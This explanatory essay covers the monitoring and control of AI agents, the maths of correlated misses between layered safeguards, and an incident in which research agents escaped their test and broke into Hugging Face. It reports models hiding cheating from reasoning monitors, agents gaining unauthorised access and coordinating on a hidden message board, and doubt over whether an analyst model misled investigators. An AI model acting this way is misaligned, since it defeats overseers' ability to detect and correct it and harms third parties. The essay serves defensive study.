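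Training can weaken a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training when the monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat, so the monitor missed cases it would have caught before.

Training favoured runs that avoided the penalty, and leaving the cheating out of the reasoning was one way to avoid it, so the model didn't have to plan the omission. A developer who saw only that the monitor raised fewer alarms could easily think the penalty had worked.

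Google avoids training its new Gemini model directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the company's safety report, quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Developers would like to use every alarm to improve the model, but Google instead uses the alarms to find and fix weaknesses in its training environments. The review also notes that the model can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. So even without training against monitors, reasoning that looks clean is weak evidence that an agent behaved well.

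### Errors that the constraint and the watchdog share

Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives the share of violations that get past both only if the safeguards miss cases independently of each other. If the purchasing firm's constraint and its watchdog each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent, then 1% should get past both.

Let A be 1 if the constraint misses a given violation and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for the watchdog. Both miss the violation when AB = 1. The average of AB equals the product of the averages of A and B plus their covariance. If each layer misses a share p, the product is p². The covariance is the correlation r between the misses multiplied by both standard deviations, each of which is √[p(1 − p)]. So

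share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Watchdog catches, of those the constraint missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many violations get through as the simple multiplication suggests. The watchdog catches 90% of all violations, but fewer than half of those that get past the constraint, as the last column shows. A firm that tests its watchdog only in isolation will therefore overestimate how much protection it adds.

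An agent and its watchdog tend to miss the same problems when they rely on the same information or the same reading of a rule. For example, an ordering agent and its watchdog may both treat a forged email from the manager as genuine if both read it. They will also both miss every purchase split across several orders if they treat each order as a separate purchase. Using different models would not help in the second case, because both would still be misreading the rule in the same way.

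The two AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation are a real case of a second opinion that didn't help. Both ran on Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An internal OpenAI model ran most or all of the others. The investigators worried that this connection to the attacking agents made the analysis less trustworthy. They said they couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, although they found no specific case of it lying. Because they didn't repeat the work with another company's model, we can't tell how much of the analysts' credulity came from using a related model and how much is common to language models.

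#### Does it help to mix model families?

Apollo Research, as described earlier, advises customers to use a watchdog from a different company than the agent. The formula shows why this could be worthwhile even if the other company's model is worse at the job. When the two layers miss different shares p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the built-in constraint misses 10% of violations. A watchdog from the same model family also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 5.5% of violations get past both. A watchdog from another family misses 15%, but the correlation is only 0.1, so about 2.6% get past both, less than half as many. At that correlation, the second watchdog could miss about 40% of violations before the constraint and watchdog together missed as many as in the first case.

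These correlations are invented, and the benefit depends on how far a new model family lowers r. It probably doesn't lower r to zero, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and two unrelated models that read the same forged email have the same false information. The advice is still sensible because it is easy to follow, but changing what the second layer looks at should usually help more than changing the model. For example, a few lines of code can check the approval number in the manager's records without reading the email.

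Layers with different specialities can do slightly better than independent ones. If the constraint and the watchdog each missed 10% of violations but never the same one, the correlation between their misses would be about −0.11 and no violation would get past both.

The firm can estimate r for its own safeguards by staging 100 violations in a test copy of the system and running each layer separately on all of them, including those the other layer stops. Suppose the constraint and the watchdog each miss 10 violations, including 4 that both miss. The correlation is then (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. This estimate is rough because there are so few shared misses, and the firm would probably learn more from reading those four cases than from the number.

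### Alarms that nobody acts on

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring produced several correct warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report describes these signs and the responses:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
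| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, shut the server down and made fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
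| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first three signs and before the fourth. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure.

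The agents' task on 27 June was to find and exploit security flaws, so scanning a network would look like part of the job, which makes the responders' decision easier to understand. An alarm with an obvious innocent explanation is easy to dismiss, and their explanation was partly true, because the activity did come from the test. But they still needed to ask whether it had stayed within the test's limits.

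One team at the company had seen the message board in May, and the responders in June also knew about it. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't see the board's significance. The fixes therefore dealt with the server's weaknesses, and the tests restarted without a solution to the problem of agents working together.

Several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were missing. The company had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the standard product instructions and without auto-review, in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they go ahead. OpenAI did monitor the reasoning of some internal agents, but mainly those that wrote code for its staff rather than those in research tests.

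OpenAI says that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. It also says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made them after studying the incident and improving its detection of this kind of behaviour, so we can't infer from them how well the monitors would catch a different incident in future. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and the staff on 27 June did not stop it.

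The changes to how staff respond may therefore matter more. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June test, which continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, would have continued only if somebody could show that the alert was wrong. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and is setting out who has the authority to stop what.

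On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model behind most of the attack. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. It has tightened network access and is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch, and sensors on individual machines. The company concluded in its report that prevention, detection and response each need several independent controls.

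Pausing whenever there is doubt wastes a lot of time if most alarms are false, as they easily can be when bad behaviour is rare. It can also wear people out. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a job involving five agents may produce five approval requests instead of one, and that people who receive too many begin to approve them without reading. An attacker can exploit this by making a dangerous request at a busy time. The purchasing firm could group all requests about one purchase into a single alert that shows the total, and reserve phone calls for payments it can't reverse. If the manager doesn't answer, the payment should stay on hold.

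### Network logs or AI watchdogs?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, favours network logs over AI watchdogs. Network equipment records a connection however persuasive the agent's reason for making it, and that reason doesn't affect the result when a fixed rule is applied to the log. If a system is supposed to be isolated, any connection to the outside is a violation, and nobody needs a language model to interpret it. A log kept on separate equipment is also harder for an agent to falsify than a transcript.

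The incident partly supports this view. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that detected scanning and unusual requests. But no such alert led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Some of the company's research needed software packages or web pages, so OpenAI couldn't treat all outside access as forbidden. When some routes are permitted, a log shows that an agent used one, but doesn't always show whether the agent had a good reason.

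The usual reply to Willison's position is that there is too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work, for all 1,300. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis.

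Using AI analysts sped up the investigation but also introduced errors. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote over a thousand pages, which the investigators couldn't check in full. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

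The volume of data is a strong argument for using AI to review transcripts but a much weaker one for logs. A simple program can compare millions of connections with a list of permitted destinations without a language model. AI is necessary when someone has to work out what the activity means. For instance, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. They could learn this from the agents' messages and reasoning but not from a list of connections.

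So the two methods are better at different jobs, and a firm can trust the log over the AI watchdog where they conflict. The purchasing firm's closest equivalent to a network log is its bank statement. Every night, a short program could match each payment with an approval in the manager's records, adding up payments that share a purchase number. The program would report 6,000 euros spent on workstations without an approval, even if the AI watchdog had accepted every agent's reasonable-sounding explanation. It would miss a 3,000-euro order that went to a supplier because of hidden text on the supplier's website, since that payment would match the rules and the problem can only be found by reading the website.
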